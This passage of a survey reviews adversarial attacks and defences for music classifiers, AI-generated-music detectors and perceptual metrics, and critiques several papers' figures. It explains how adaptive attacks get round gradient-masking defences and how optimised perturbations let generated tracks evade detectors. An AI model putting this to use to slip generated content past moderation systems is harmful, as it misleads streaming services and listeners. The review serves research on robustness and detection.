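One possible explanation is that the researchers counted success per segment and accuracy per clip. The genre model splits a clip into ten-second segments and averages their probabilities. Suppose an attack on a three-segment clip raises a different wrong genre to 0.45 in each segment, while the right genre stays at 0.40 in all three. The model would then mislabel every segment but label the whole clip correctly, because the right genre has the highest average. The paper does not describe such a procedure, so this is a guess.

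The cover-song figures could be consistent, but the paper does not define success for a system that returns a ranked list. If success means that the first result is wrong, a song with eleven other versions can still have an average precision of up to 0.81, because those versions may fill the next eleven places. An mAP of 0.488 would then be possible despite a success rate of 92.8%. If success means that no right version appears in the top ten, the mAP for such songs could hardly exceed 0.40, which is less than the paper reports. The same success rate could therefore mean that the search is slightly worse or that it is nearly useless. Even without an attack, CoverHunter's first result was wrong for about 7% of SHS100K queries, according to its developers.

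The scores before the attack raise another doubt, because they equal published ones. CoverHunter's 0.845 is what its developers reported for the smaller model on a different dataset, Da-TACOS. They reported 0.858 on SHS100K. A new test could have produced a slightly lower score, especially since researchers download the recordings from web links that may stop working, but the exact match suggests someone may have copied the number from the wrong column.

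The genre model's accuracy of 0.828 equals the average Hung and colleagues obtained over five training runs on a version of GTZAN without its known faults. That version has 290 test clips, so 240 correct answers would give 0.828, but no whole number of correct answers gives the black-box result of 0.601. The researchers must therefore have averaged several runs or used other clips. In a companion paper about a defence, Liu and colleagues report the same 0.828 for a genre model they call a ResNet, although the ResNet that Hung and colleagues trained for comparison scored 0.666.

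If the starting scores were copied, the falls in mAP and accuracy could be somewhat larger or smaller than they appear. But a drop from about 0.85 to 0.49 is far larger than the gap between CoverHunter's published scores, and the ranking of the attacks does not depend on the starting scores. The mAP and accuracy after the attack are therefore better evidence than the success rates, although they come from a single group.

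Public code would settle most of these questions, including the sign of the attack term, but the project page doesn't link to any. Neither that page nor the conference programme mentions a correction. *MAIA* was peer reviewed, but as of October 2026 no corrected version or independent replication appears to have been published.

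## 2025: Measuring the gap between models and listeners, and training against it

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) used SNR and similar measures but noted that nobody yet knew how closely they follow human hearing. In November 2025, Liu and colleagues published a companion paper to *MAIA* that examined this question for music. They compared the common measures with judgements they had collected from 200 listeners, and built a model, PAMT, meant to agree with listeners better. They then used PAMT to train a cover song system and a genre classifier to resist attacks.

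### What the listeners judged

The team took 1,000 tracks from three public collections, cut them into ten-second clips and altered the clips in six ways.

| Change | Range |
|---|---|
| Random noise, limited in total size ($L_2$) | 1% to 100% of the music's average level |
| Random noise, limited per sample ($L_\infty$) | 0.1% to 1% of the music's peak |
| Noise in one of the frequency bands that hearing separates | 10% to 50% of the band's energy |
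| Pitch shift | up to 5 semitones up or down |
| Speed change | 0.8 to 1.2 times |
| Dynamic range compression, which turns down loud sounds | ratios from 2:1 to 8:1 |

This produced 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. In the first task, volunteers used their own headphones and rated each pair from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). At least five people rated each pair. A quarter of the 200 volunteers had a background in music.

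Ratings are noisy because one person's 2 may be another's 3. The second task avoided this problem by playing volunteers the original and two altered versions and asking which version sounded closer to the original. Six versions of a clip make 15 pairs, and Liu and colleagues compared all 15 for each of 3,000 originals, or 45,000 in total. Each version's score is the number of comparisons it won out of five. The paper mentions 1,000 tracks in one place and 3,000 in another, which would be consistent if each track supplied three clips.

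These scores compare the versions of one clip with each other, but don't measure how audible the change in each version is. If all six changes to a clip were barely audible, the versions would still share 15 wins, and some would look much worse than others. Even a perfect measure of audibility would therefore not agree completely with the scores.

Neither task, as described, included identical pairs, which are needed to show that a change is inaudible. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022), by contrast, gave 35 people 30 pairs of speech clips, nine of them identical, and asked whether the clips in each pair differed.

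### Comparing the measures with the listeners

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the values themselves and looks only at their order. If $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are $n$ items without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose listeners rank five altered versions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, from most to least similar, and a measure ranks the same versions 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3. The squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho = 1 - 84/120 = 0.3$. A measure that ranked them 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5 would score 0.7.

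Most of the measures compare the two clips directly. Log-spectral distance compares their spectrograms on a logarithmic scale, and PEMO-Q passes both clips through a model of human hearing. Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) compares embeddings instead. It describes each recording, or set of recordings, by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its embeddings and computes

$$\mathrm{FAD} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

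The result depends on which network supplies the embeddings. MERT, a pre-trained music model, did best of the four that Liu and colleagues tried. The table shows how well each measure agreed with the forced choices in the held-out test data.

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Three models of speech quality or similarity | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q | 0.31 |
| Log-spectral distance | 0.32 |
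| FAD with embeddings from general audio networks | 0.33 to 0.38 |
| FAD with MERT embeddings | 0.44 |
| MERT with a simple trained head | 0.55 |
| PAMT | 0.65 |

Agreement with the ratings was lower, at 0.18 for SNR and 0.35 for FAD with MERT.

If the scores and the measures followed bell-shaped distributions, these numbers would roughly mean that SNR puts about 59% of pairs in the same order as the listeners, compared with 50% for guessing. FAD with MERT would match the listeners on about 65% of pairs and PAMT on about 73%.

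SNR scores low partly because it depends on the two waveforms lining up. If a clip plays 1% faster, its waveform soon stops matching the original, and subtracting one from the other leaves a "perturbation" with about twice the music's power. The SNR is then around −3 dB. Noise as loud as the music gets a better SNR, 0 dB, even though it would ruin the recording and many listeners would not notice the change of speed. Because the study pools all six kinds of change, it shows that SNR cannot compare noise with a change of speed or pitch, but not how well SNR ranks different amounts of noise, which is how most papers on attacks use it.

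### Where features and hearing differ

MERT's embeddings matched the listeners' choices more closely than any direct comparison of the sound did, including one based on a model of the ear. MERT has therefore learned something about what makes two clips sound alike. But the correlation was only 0.44, so there are still many cases where listeners barely notice a change that moves the embedding a long way, or the reverse.

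Attacks exploit the first kind of mismatch. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) describes an attack on genre classification that could change the label 99% of the time by altering at most 1,000 of the about 240,000 frequency values in a GTZAN clip. The paper also built signals from the frequencies that were sufficient for a classifier to assign a genre. To people, these signals did not sound like music of any genre.

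That last finding is an example of the reverse mismatch, in which a model treats as equivalent sounds that people hear as completely different. Feather and colleagues tested this systematically in 2023, as *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes. They took a recording, noted the values it produced in one layer of a network, and synthesised a different sound that produced the same values. Their auditory networks recognised 793 spoken words. When the matched layer was deep in the network, people could hardly recognise any words in the synthesised sounds. Adversarial training narrowed this gap more than the other remedies they tried but did not close it.

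The listening study tested MERT's embeddings and not CoverHunter's, so it did not measure either mismatch in the systems that Liu and colleagues later defended. A perfect match with human hearing would also not suit every task. A listener will say that a song and a copy five semitones higher sound different, but a cover song system should treat them as the same composition.

### How PAMT works

PAMT, short for Perceptually-Aligned MERT Transformer, adds a small trained network, called a head, to MERT, whose own parameters stay fixed. The head converts MERT's series of 768-number embeddings into a series of 128-number embeddings.

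The head is a transformer, a type of network built around attention, with four layers. During training, the system alters each clip in one of the six ways and tells the head which change it made and how strong the change was. A small network first converts this information into a list $c$ of 64 numbers. In each layer of the transformer, $c$ then determines a scale $\gamma$ and an offset $\beta$ for every value $h$:

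$$\mathrm{FiLM}(h, c) = \gamma(c)\odot h + \beta(c)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. For example, if a pitch shift disturbs some of MERT's features more than others, the head can scale those features down when $c$ indicates a pitch shift.

Training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of an original and its altered copy together and pushes other clips away. Let $s^+$ be the cosine similarity between the original and its altered copy, each averaged over time, and let $s_k$ be the similarity between the original and another clip $k$ in the same batch. The loss is

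$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s^+/0.1}}{e^{s^+/0.1}+\sum_k e^{s_k/0.1}}.$$

The model trains on 32 clips at a time. If the altered copy has a similarity of 0.9 and the 31 other clips have 0.5 each, the fraction is 0.64 and the loss is 0.45. If the others fall to 0.3, the fraction rises to 0.93 and the loss falls to 0.07.

This loss does not use the listeners' judgements. It trains the head to treat an altered copy as the same as its original, whether the change is a faint noise or a shift of five semitones. If training succeeded completely, every altered copy would be at distance zero from its original and PAMT could not rank them. Its agreement with listeners must come from the differences that remain, perhaps because changes that are easy to hear are also harder to remove from the embeddings.

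Listeners do affect the result indirectly, because Liu and colleagues stopped training when the correlation with human scores no longer improved on a validation set. They describe only an 80/20 split into training and test data, so it is unclear where the validation set came from. If it overlapped with the test data, the 0.65 is too high. It is also unclear whether they kept all versions of a track on the same side of the split.

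### Training within a perceptual distance

The defence uses PAMT to define which attacks the system should withstand. The distance between a recording $A$ and an altered version $A'$ is the $L_2$ distance between their time-averaged PAMT embeddings, $\bar z(A)$ and $\bar z(A')$:

$$d_{\mathrm{PAMT}}(A', A) = \lVert \bar z(A') - \bar z(A) \rVert_2$$

Adversarial training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss on the worst version within a distance $\varepsilon$:

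$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(A,y)}\Big[\max_{d_{\mathrm{PAMT}}(A',A)\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(\bar z(A')),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the most damaging version of the recording, and the outer part trains the classifier $f_\theta$ to label that version correctly. Mądry and colleagues used the same two-level problem for images, but limited how much each pixel could change.

Work on images shows why a different limit might help. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained image classifiers with this method, limiting the changes by a distance computed from a network's internal values. They tested the classifiers on photographs with five kinds of attack, including small changes to every pixel, slight warping and shifts in colour. Union accuracy is the share of images on which a classifier withstands all five. A classifier trained on changes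 with an $L_\infty$ limit was 56% accurate against that kind of attack, but only 4% accurate under an $L_2$ limit. Its union accuracy was 0.5%, compared with 32.5% for the classifier trained with the perceptual distance, whose training included none of the five attacks.

Liu and colleagues report a similar worst-case figure for music. They compared PAMT with standard adversarial training, which limits the change to the audio itself, and with the same defence built on MERT and a simpler head.

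| Defence | Covers, no attack (mAP) | Covers, worst case (mAP) | Genre, no attack (accuracy) | Genre, worst case (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.845 | 0.021 | 0.828 | 0.035 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.820 | 0.315 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| MERT with simpler head | 0.831 | 0.415 | 0.812 | 0.402 |
| PAMT | 0.835 | 0.535 | 0.818 | 0.465 |

By these figures, even standard adversarial training helps considerably, unlike in the 2015 experiment on Latin music. PAMT does better on both tasks and loses only one point on unaltered music. The defended genre classifier still mislabels more than half of the attacked clips.

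The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 9.15%. This is the mean of two gains over MERT with the simpler head, 12.0 percentage points for covers and 6.3 for genre, which are measured with different kinds of score. The average gain over standard adversarial training is 17.75 points, so the abstract uses the stricter comparison.

### Audible changes and unnamed attacks

Most of the changes that Liu and colleagues trained on are audible, although they call them imperceptible. Five semitones is the distance from C to F, and a 20% change of speed takes a song from 120 beats per minute to 96 or 144. If the software draws pitch shifts evenly from the whole range, only 2% of them are smaller than a tenth of a semitone. The music stays recognisable after these changes, but that is a looser standard than imperceptibility.

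The changes are also random, even though the paper calls them adversarial. This matters because white noise barely reduced the accuracy of Prinz and colleagues' instrument classifier, while a deliberately chosen perturbation of the same size ruined it. Listeners may also react differently to the two, because gradient attacks often concentrate the perturbation in particular parts of the spectrum. Laidlaw and colleagues, by contrast, showed participants images produced by real attacks. The 200 volunteers heard no optimised perturbations, although their judgements of music may still be a good guide to how such perturbations sound.

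The worst-case figures are harder to assess because Liu and colleagues do not list the attacks used, the attack strengths or the datasets. Several weak attacks can together produce a very low figure. If six attacks each reduced a classifier's accuracy to 60%, and each succeeded independently of the others, the classifier would withstand all six on only 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of the clips. In practice, the attacks would often succeed on the same clips, so the figure would be higher.

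Random changes alone probably did not reduce the cover song system to 0.021. In *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions*, Araz, Serrà and colleagues (2026) shifted the pitch of queries by up to 12 semitones or played them at anything from half to double speed, often with strong equalisation as well. They left about a quarter of the queries at their original pitch and speed. These changes lowered the mAP of CLEWS, a 2025 cover identification network, from 0.805 to 0.751 on SHS100K. In *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem* (2026), pitch-shifted copies also stayed well within CLEWS's matching distance of their originals at every strength tested.

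CoverHunter, the system that Liu and colleagues defended, lost about a third of its score in the same test by Araz and colleagues, falling from 0.129 to 0.086. Even the starting score was surprisingly low, since CoverHunter's developers had reported 0.858 on SHS100K and Araz and colleagues used the official code. They searched with whole tracks cut into segments and used an approximate search method, which may account for some of the difference, but they do not explain it.

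The paper also gives too little detail to tell what the defended cover song system is. In the training formula, the classifier receives only an average PAMT embedding of 128 numbers, whereas CoverHunter works on spectrograms. If that average replaced the spectrogram, an mAP of 0.835 would be remarkable. Araz and colleagues tested CLAP, a general model of audio and text, which recognised recordings fairly well but scored only 0.027 at finding versions of a song. A trained head using MERT might do better than CLAP did without extra training.

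### When nobody knows which change to expect

The head needs the type of change as an input. An experimenter who made the change can supply this, but a service that receives an upload doesn't know whether anyone altered the file, let alone how. An optimised perturbation may also not belong to any of the six kinds. Liu and colleagues do not state what they gave the head in such cases. A fixed neutral value would work, but the head would then operate under conditions absent from its training.

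The same question affects the correlation of 0.65. If the head received the type and strength of each change during the test, it had information that the other measures lacked. Knowing that one version contains noise at 90% of the music's level and another at 5% is enough to guess which one listeners preferred. The gain from 0.55 to 0.65 could come partly from this information. A simple control would be to predict the listeners' choices from the type and strength of the change alone.

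A deeper weakness of the defence is that its distance is measured on the same embedding the classifier reads, so a small distance guarantees a small change to the classifier's input. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, a shift of at most $\varepsilon$ in the embedding changes the score by at most $\lVert w \rVert_2\,\varepsilon$. If the correct genre leads by more than that, no attack within the limit can change the label.

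A real attacker does not have to respect that limit. The attacker only needs people not to notice the change, so the defence works only if every change that people would not notice also moves the PAMT embedding very little. A correlation of 0.65 on random changes does not establish this, because MERT and the head are neural networks, and an attacker can search for a faint perturbation that moves their output a long way.

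Similar searches have succeeded against other learned measures. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* used the same kind of forced choice for images, with one original and two distorted versions. It found that small perturbations to the version closer to the original could reverse how every measure it tested ranked the two. The speech study with 35 listeners attacked a network that predicts how people rate sound quality, and adversarial training cut the resulting errors by more than half but did not eliminate them.

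The results for images also show how much a fixed list of attacks can miss. An optimised attack limited only by Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual distance reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.5% to 2.4%. Their distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed different types of attack. This figure uses averages over many images, so it is not comparable with PAMT's, but such close agreement with human judgement did not make the classifier safe. Liu and colleagues report no equivalent test.

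### Why a defence needs adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Research on images shows that testing a defence without one can give misleading results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading machine learning conference. Seven appeared to work because they left the attacker without a useful gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed. The paper's attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

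A defence can make the gradient less useful to an attacker in several ways. It may include a step that has no gradient, such as rounding, or change the input randomly so that each gradient points in a different direction. It may also be so deep that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows too large to use. Attackers have a known way around each of these. Suppose a music service compresses every upload to MP3 before classifying it. The attacker runs the real compression when computing the output, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This is often accurate enough, because the compressed file is close to the original. The attacker can deal with random changes by averaging the gradient over many samples.

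Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason: an attack without a size limit sometimes fails, as happened with the convolutional network in 2015; a one-step attack works better than a many-step one; or a black-box attack works better than a white-box one.

Two years later, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen of them and substantially weakened every one. Many of their attacks used only standard tools with better settings. One defence combined several networks and had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%, and using 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%. Restarting the attack and adding a second method reduced it to zero.

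One of the thirteen defenses, designed for speech, transcribed the first half of a recording separately and raised an alarm if the result did not match the beginning of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues computed perturbations that produced the desired words in both transcripts. The attack always succeeded, and the typical largest change to a sample rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

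Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of this work with a program that searches combinations of known techniques. The program found 3% to 51% more adversarial examples than the leading standard test on 10 of 24 defences, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. Even so, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) observes that many academic evaluations of defences still use attacks that do not adapt.

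PAMT has a better starting point than most of the broken defences because it relies on adversarial training, which held up best in the 2018 study, where Mądry and colleagues' classifier kept an accuracy of 47%. But adversarial training protects only against the kind of change used in training, and for PAMT that depends on a distance measure nobody has attacked. Liu and colleagues do not state whether they computed their test attacks on the defended or undefended systems. If they used the undefended systems, the 0.535 and 0.465 are results for transfer attacks, which are usually weaker.

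An adaptive attack would be straightforward to set up, since MERT, the head and the classifier all have gradients. The attacker could choose a target song with a different label and look for a perturbation that gives the original song the same PAMT embedding as the target. Tramèr and colleagues used this technique against several defences that try to detect attacks. The attacker would limit the perturbation with a measure based on hearing, such as a masking threshold, instead of the PAMT distance, and would give the head the same description of the change as the deployed system does.

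The result would still need a listening test, because a defence can also succeed by making attacks audible. *Dompteur* (2021), a defence for speech recognition, was designed to do this. Its developers asked people to rate attacked speech, music and birdsong against the unaltered recordings, and concluded that the defence forced the perturbations into the audible range. Liu and colleagues had 200 volunteers but do not report playing them any attacks on the defended systems.

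## 2025–2026: Interpretable models, filter attacks and detectors of AI-generated music

PAMT relies on adversarial training. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tested whether a model might resist attacks without it if the model based its decisions on qualities that musicians can hear.

### An emotion model based on musical qualities

The models predict the emotions that film music expresses. The dataset contains 360 excerpts from 110 soundtracks. Experts rated each excerpt for anger, fear, sadness, happiness, tenderness, tension, energy and valence (how pleasant the emotion is). All the models are convolutional networks that take a spectrogram of ten seconds of music as input.

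The black-box network predicts the eight ratings directly. The interpretable one first reduces the music to seven numbers: melodiousness, articulation, rhythmic stability, rhythmic complexity, tonal stability, dissonance, and how major or minor the music sounds. If $m(x)$ is this list of seven numbers, the emotion ratings are weighted sums of them:

$$e(x) = W m(x) + b$$

A user can therefore see, for example, how much dissonance contributed to a high tension rating. The network learns to match both musicians' ratings of the seven qualities and the experts' emotion ratings, with equal weight on each.

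A layer of only seven numbers might itself make a network harder to attack, so Hoedt and colleagues trained another network with the same layer but without the musicians' ratings. Its seven numbers therefore have no agreed meaning. They also trained both black-box networks adversarially.

The attack repeats FGSM in small steps, as in Koerich and colleagues' study. Emotion ratings are numbers, not classes, so the attacker maximises the squared error of the predictions. The attack took up to 1,000 steps and could change each input value by at most 0.001. The SNR was about 32 to 37 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude was 1.4% to 2.5% of the signal's. The three researchers did not run a listening test, but they describe similar changes at about 40 dB in earlier work as moderately perceptible, so people could probably hear these.

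| Network | Correlation with experts' ratings, no attack | Rise in error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.73 | large |
| Black box with seven-number layer | 0.70 | large |
| Interpretable | 0.67 | much smaller |
| Black box, adversarially trained | 0.67 | much smaller |
| Black box with seven-number layer, adversarially trained | 0.66 | much smaller |

The paper shows the rise in error only in a plot. Before the attack, every network's average error was 0.10 or 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under attack, the black-box networks gave some ratings far outside that scale. The interpretable network was about as robust as the adversarially trained ones and about as accurate on unaltered music.

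The difference between the interpretable network and each black box was statistically significant, but the test probably overstates the certainty. Its 359 degrees of freedom suggest that the researchers treated 36 test excerpts in each of ten training runs as 360 independent results.

### Why musical qualities might help

An attack can change an emotion rating only by changing at least one of the seven numbers. These numbers are the network's estimates of qualities such as dissonance and rhythmic stability, and an attacker can change them with faint noise that would not affect a perfect measurement. The more plausible benefit comes from training, because a network that must also predict the seven qualities is less able to rely on the many accidental cues that may predict emotion in 288 training excerpts.

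The extra data could also explain the result. The musicians' ratings cover 5,000 clips, including all 360 film excerpts. If the interpretable network was trained on all of them, it had much more training music than the black boxes did. Training another network on the same clips, with labels unrelated to the qualities the musicians rated, would distinguish the two explanations.

Hoedt and colleagues used a white-box attack with the same objective and settings for all the models, without adapting it to the interpretable network. An adaptive attacker could instead push the seven numbers towards those of a very different piece.

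The step size is another reason for caution, because each step was 0.002, twice the largest allowed change. Any value that moves therefore goes straight to the limit, and later steps can only leave it there or flip it to the opposite limit. A search with smaller steps could try values in between, which might strengthen the attack and change the ranking of the models.

The interpretable network plausibly takes less compute to train than the adversarially trained networks, although the paper gives no training times. The adversarially trained networks learned from attacked music in every fifth pass through the data, and each attack took up to 50 steps. If an attack step takes about as much compute as a training step, adversarial training takes up to eleven times as much compute as ordinary training. The interpretable network avoids the extra compute but needs musicians to rate thousands of clips.

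### Attacks with an equaliser

Attacks usually change each input value separately. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) limited the attacker to one gain per frequency band of a mel spectrogram, held constant for the whole clip. Sturm had tried random filters of this kind on genre classifiers, whereas Dettmer and colleagues used gradients to choose the gains.

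The attack starts with a gain of 1 in every band, which changes nothing. At each step, it adds up the gradients in a band over time and moves the band's gain $h_i$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$h_i \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(h_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{ij}},\; 1-\epsilon,\; 1+\epsilon\Big)$$

Here $x'_{ij} = h_i x_{ij}$ is the altered value in band $i$ at moment $j$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, no band changes by more than 10%. With $\epsilon = 1$, the attacker can silence a band or double it.

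The targets were PaSST, a transformer that takes 128 mel bands, and CNN14, a convolutional network that takes 64. A five-second clip has about 500 spectrogram columns at PaSST's usual settings, so an ordinary attack could set about 64,000 values separately, while the filter attack sets 128.

Such a restriction should weaken the attack considerably. If a linear model gave the 500 values in one band weights of equal size but random sign, changing them all by the same amount would typically have about 22 times the effect of changing one. An attacker who could choose each change separately would get 500 times the effect. If filter attacks still work well, the network probably responds to some bands in much the same way throughout a clip.

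Even at small values of $\epsilon$, the filters sharply reduced the networks' accuracy on environmental sounds, spoken commands and NSynth, a collection of about 306,000 instrument notes. Training the networks on recordings with random changes in volume and with parts of the spectrogram hidden did not protect them. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves.

The gradient attack did significantly better than random filters within the same limits in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. The exception was CNN14 on instrument notes. That network was vulnerable to filtering, but the experiment does not show that a filter chosen by gradient was more effective than a random one.

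The published formula may explain part of this. A gain has more effect where the band is loud, so the exact gradient with respect to $h_i$ multiplies each term in the sum by $x_{ij}$. The formula omits this factor, so it gives the silence after a note as much influence as the note. The search was incomplete, because at $\epsilon = 1$ the attack did not reliably find the solution of setting every gain to zero, which erases the sound.

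Adversarial training made PaSST more robust on all three datasets. Dettmer and colleagues trained one model for each limit from 0.1 to 1.0 and tested it with the same kind of attack. Accuracy still fell when the test attack exceeded the limit used in training. Larger training limits slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered sounds. Adversarial training took up to ten times as long on the two larger datasets.

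Microphones and rooms also favour some frequencies, so a set of gains is closer to what a real device might do than arbitrary changes to a spectrogram. But the attack changes the spectrogram, and the researchers do not report whether the networks also misclassify the filtered audio. They judged small filters hard to notice based on examples they published, and did not run a listening study. Large filters alter the timbre of instrument notes, and if they alter it enough, a listener might also classify the note differently.

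### Pre-trained music models

PaSST and CNN14 were pre-trained on a large collection of general audio before Dettmer and colleagues trained them further, so pre-training alone does not make a network robust. This is less clear for models pre-trained on music, such as MERT. Liu and colleagues cited MERT's lack of protection against imperceptible perturbations as a reason for developing PAMT, but they did not test this by attacking MERT.

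An attack on such a model $\phi$ would not need a label. The attacker could look for a small perturbation that moves the embedding as far as possible:

$$\text{maximise } \lVert \phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x) \rVert_2 \quad \text{while } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

One perturbation might disrupt several systems that reuse the same embeddings. No attack of this kind on MERT appears to have been published, although Singh and colleagues tested MERT-based fingerprints against ordinary changes such as pitch shifts.

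### Detectors of AI-generated music

The French streaming service Deezer has reported that half of its daily uploads are entirely AI-generated, according to *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, 2026). Services use detectors to find such tracks, and some uploaders have a financial reason to evade detection. Ordinary edits may be enough to mislead a detector, even when nobody makes them for that purpose.

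In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), all at Deezer, trained a network to recognise traces left by music generators' decoders, which turn compressed internal data into audio. They passed 25,000 human-made tracks through nine decoder settings and trained the network to tell the originals from the copies. The originals and copies had the same music and file format, so the network could not rely on differences in genre or compression.

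It was 99.8% accurate on unaltered audio. The table shows how it performed after edits it was not trained on. The last column is the average over the nine decoder settings.

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Copies detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% |
| Equalisation | 97.6% | 96% |
| Reverberation | 96.9% | 94% |
| Tempo change of up to 20% | 88.6% | 78% |
| MP3 at 64 kilobits per second | 73.8% | 49% |
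| Pitch shift of up to two semitones | 66.6% | 34% |
| White noise | 66.6% | 33% |
| Opus at 64 kilobits per second | 64.6% | 30% |
| AAC at 64 kilobits per second | 58.4% | 17% |

Overall accuracy understates the failures because half the test music was human-made, and the network still classified more than 99% of that half correctly after every edit. A detector that labelled everything human-made would score 50%. Afchar and colleagues concluded that the network detects decoder traces and labels music human-made when it finds none, so an edit only has to hide the traces for AI-generated music to pass as human-made.

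Further training on the edits restored high accuracy, but Afchar and colleagues stressed that developers will never anticipate every edit. The researchers left optimised attacks for future work.

### Making a detector ignore changes of speed

Many decoders leave energy peaks at fixed frequencies that depend on the network's design. If someone plays the track 10% faster, a peak at 8,000 hertz moves to 8,800, where the detector does not expect it. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, used the fact that playing a track at speed $\alpha$ multiplies every frequency by $\alpha$, and

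$$\log(\alpha f) = \log f + \log \alpha.$$

On a logarithmic scale, all the peaks therefore move the same distance and keep their pattern. The detector slides a learned pattern along the spectrum and uses the best match, whose position also shows how much the speed changed.

The table compares this design with an earlier peak detector by Deezer researchers on music from Suno v5, a commercial generator. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged tracks that are AI-generated, with recall, the share of AI-generated tracks that the detector flags. Test speeds ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original.

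| Detector | Training music | F1, unaltered | F1, altered speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier peak detector | unaltered | 0.998 | 0.008 |
| Earlier peak detector | altered speed | 0.885 | 0.675 |
| Sliding pattern | unaltered | 0.998 | 0.732 |
| Sliding pattern | altered speed | 0.993 | 0.986 |

Training on altered music helped both detectors but made the earlier one worse on unaltered tracks. Pitch shifting without a change of tempo remained a problem, reducing the new detector's F1 score to 0.279. The detector still ranked an AI-generated track above a human-made one in about 96% of random pairs. Its output therefore still separated the two kinds of music fairly well, but its decision threshold was wrong for pitch-shifted tracks. Dugelay and colleagues did not test equalisation or compression.

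### Broadcasts and false alarms

López-Ayala and colleagues collected 40 hours of television broadcasts, half with AI-generated music and half with human-made music, often under speech. The recordings come from a monitoring archive that keeps only low-quality audio. A detector trained on clean music had an F1 score of 0.992 on clean tracks but 0.186 on the broadcasts. Training on music mixed with speech raised the broadcast score to 0.472.

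Unfamiliar music is unlikely to explain the failure. López-Ayala and colleagues had accepted a track as AI-generated only if five detectors, including the clean-trained network, all classified the clean version that way. The network had therefore detected the same tracks before broadcasting altered them.

Detectors can also mistake edited human-made music for AI-generated music. In *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) trained PaSST to distinguish AI versions of songs on YouTube from slowed, remixed or otherwise edited human recordings. It labelled 28% of the ten-second edited clips as AI-generated. When it combined the clips of each video, its average accuracy over the two classes was 81.1%.

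This differs from the Deezer result, where edited human music caused almost no false alarms. The YouTube edits were more varied, and the training set contained only about 420 videos. Moroşanu and colleagues found the videos by searching for terms such as "AI cover" and "remix", so some labels may be wrong.

### An optimised attack on detectors

In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary edits with an optimised attack on 11 detectors. They used PGD to compute perturbations on two networks that take waveforms, M5 and RawNet2, choosing one network at random for each of ten steps, and then tested the altered tracks on every detector. The table shows the share of AI-generated tracks that each of seven detectors classified as human music.

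| Detector | Input or type | MP3 | Pitch and speed | Random noise | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | waveform | 15.2% | 26.2% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| RawNet2 | waveform | 6.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 88.1% |
| AST | spectrogram | 24.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| ResNet18 | spectrogram | 0.9% | 11.3% | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| ConvNeXt | spectrogram | 0.2% | 17.0% | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| Deezer's peak detector | spectral peaks | 12.3% | 93.6% | 19.6% | 26.4% |
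| Ircam Amplify | commercial service | 63.6% | 42.1% | 46.2% | 79.4% |

The noise is a useful control because it was much stronger than the attack. Its standard deviation was 0.025, while the attack could change each sample by at most 0.005. The noise barely affected M5, but the model missed more than nine tracks in ten after the attack.

The perturbations transferred poorly to the spectrogram networks, but this does not show that those networks are robust, because the study included no attacks computed against them. Such an attack might succeed as often as PGD did on M5.

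Ircam Amplify missed 79.4% of the attacked tracks, although the attackers had no access to its model. It also missed 28.9% of unaltered tracks and 46.2% of tracks with noise, so the attack does not account for all of these errors. Converting the clips to the format that M5 and RawNet2 require could also have contributed, because Dugelay and colleagues cite research in which resampling alone changed the output of many detectors.

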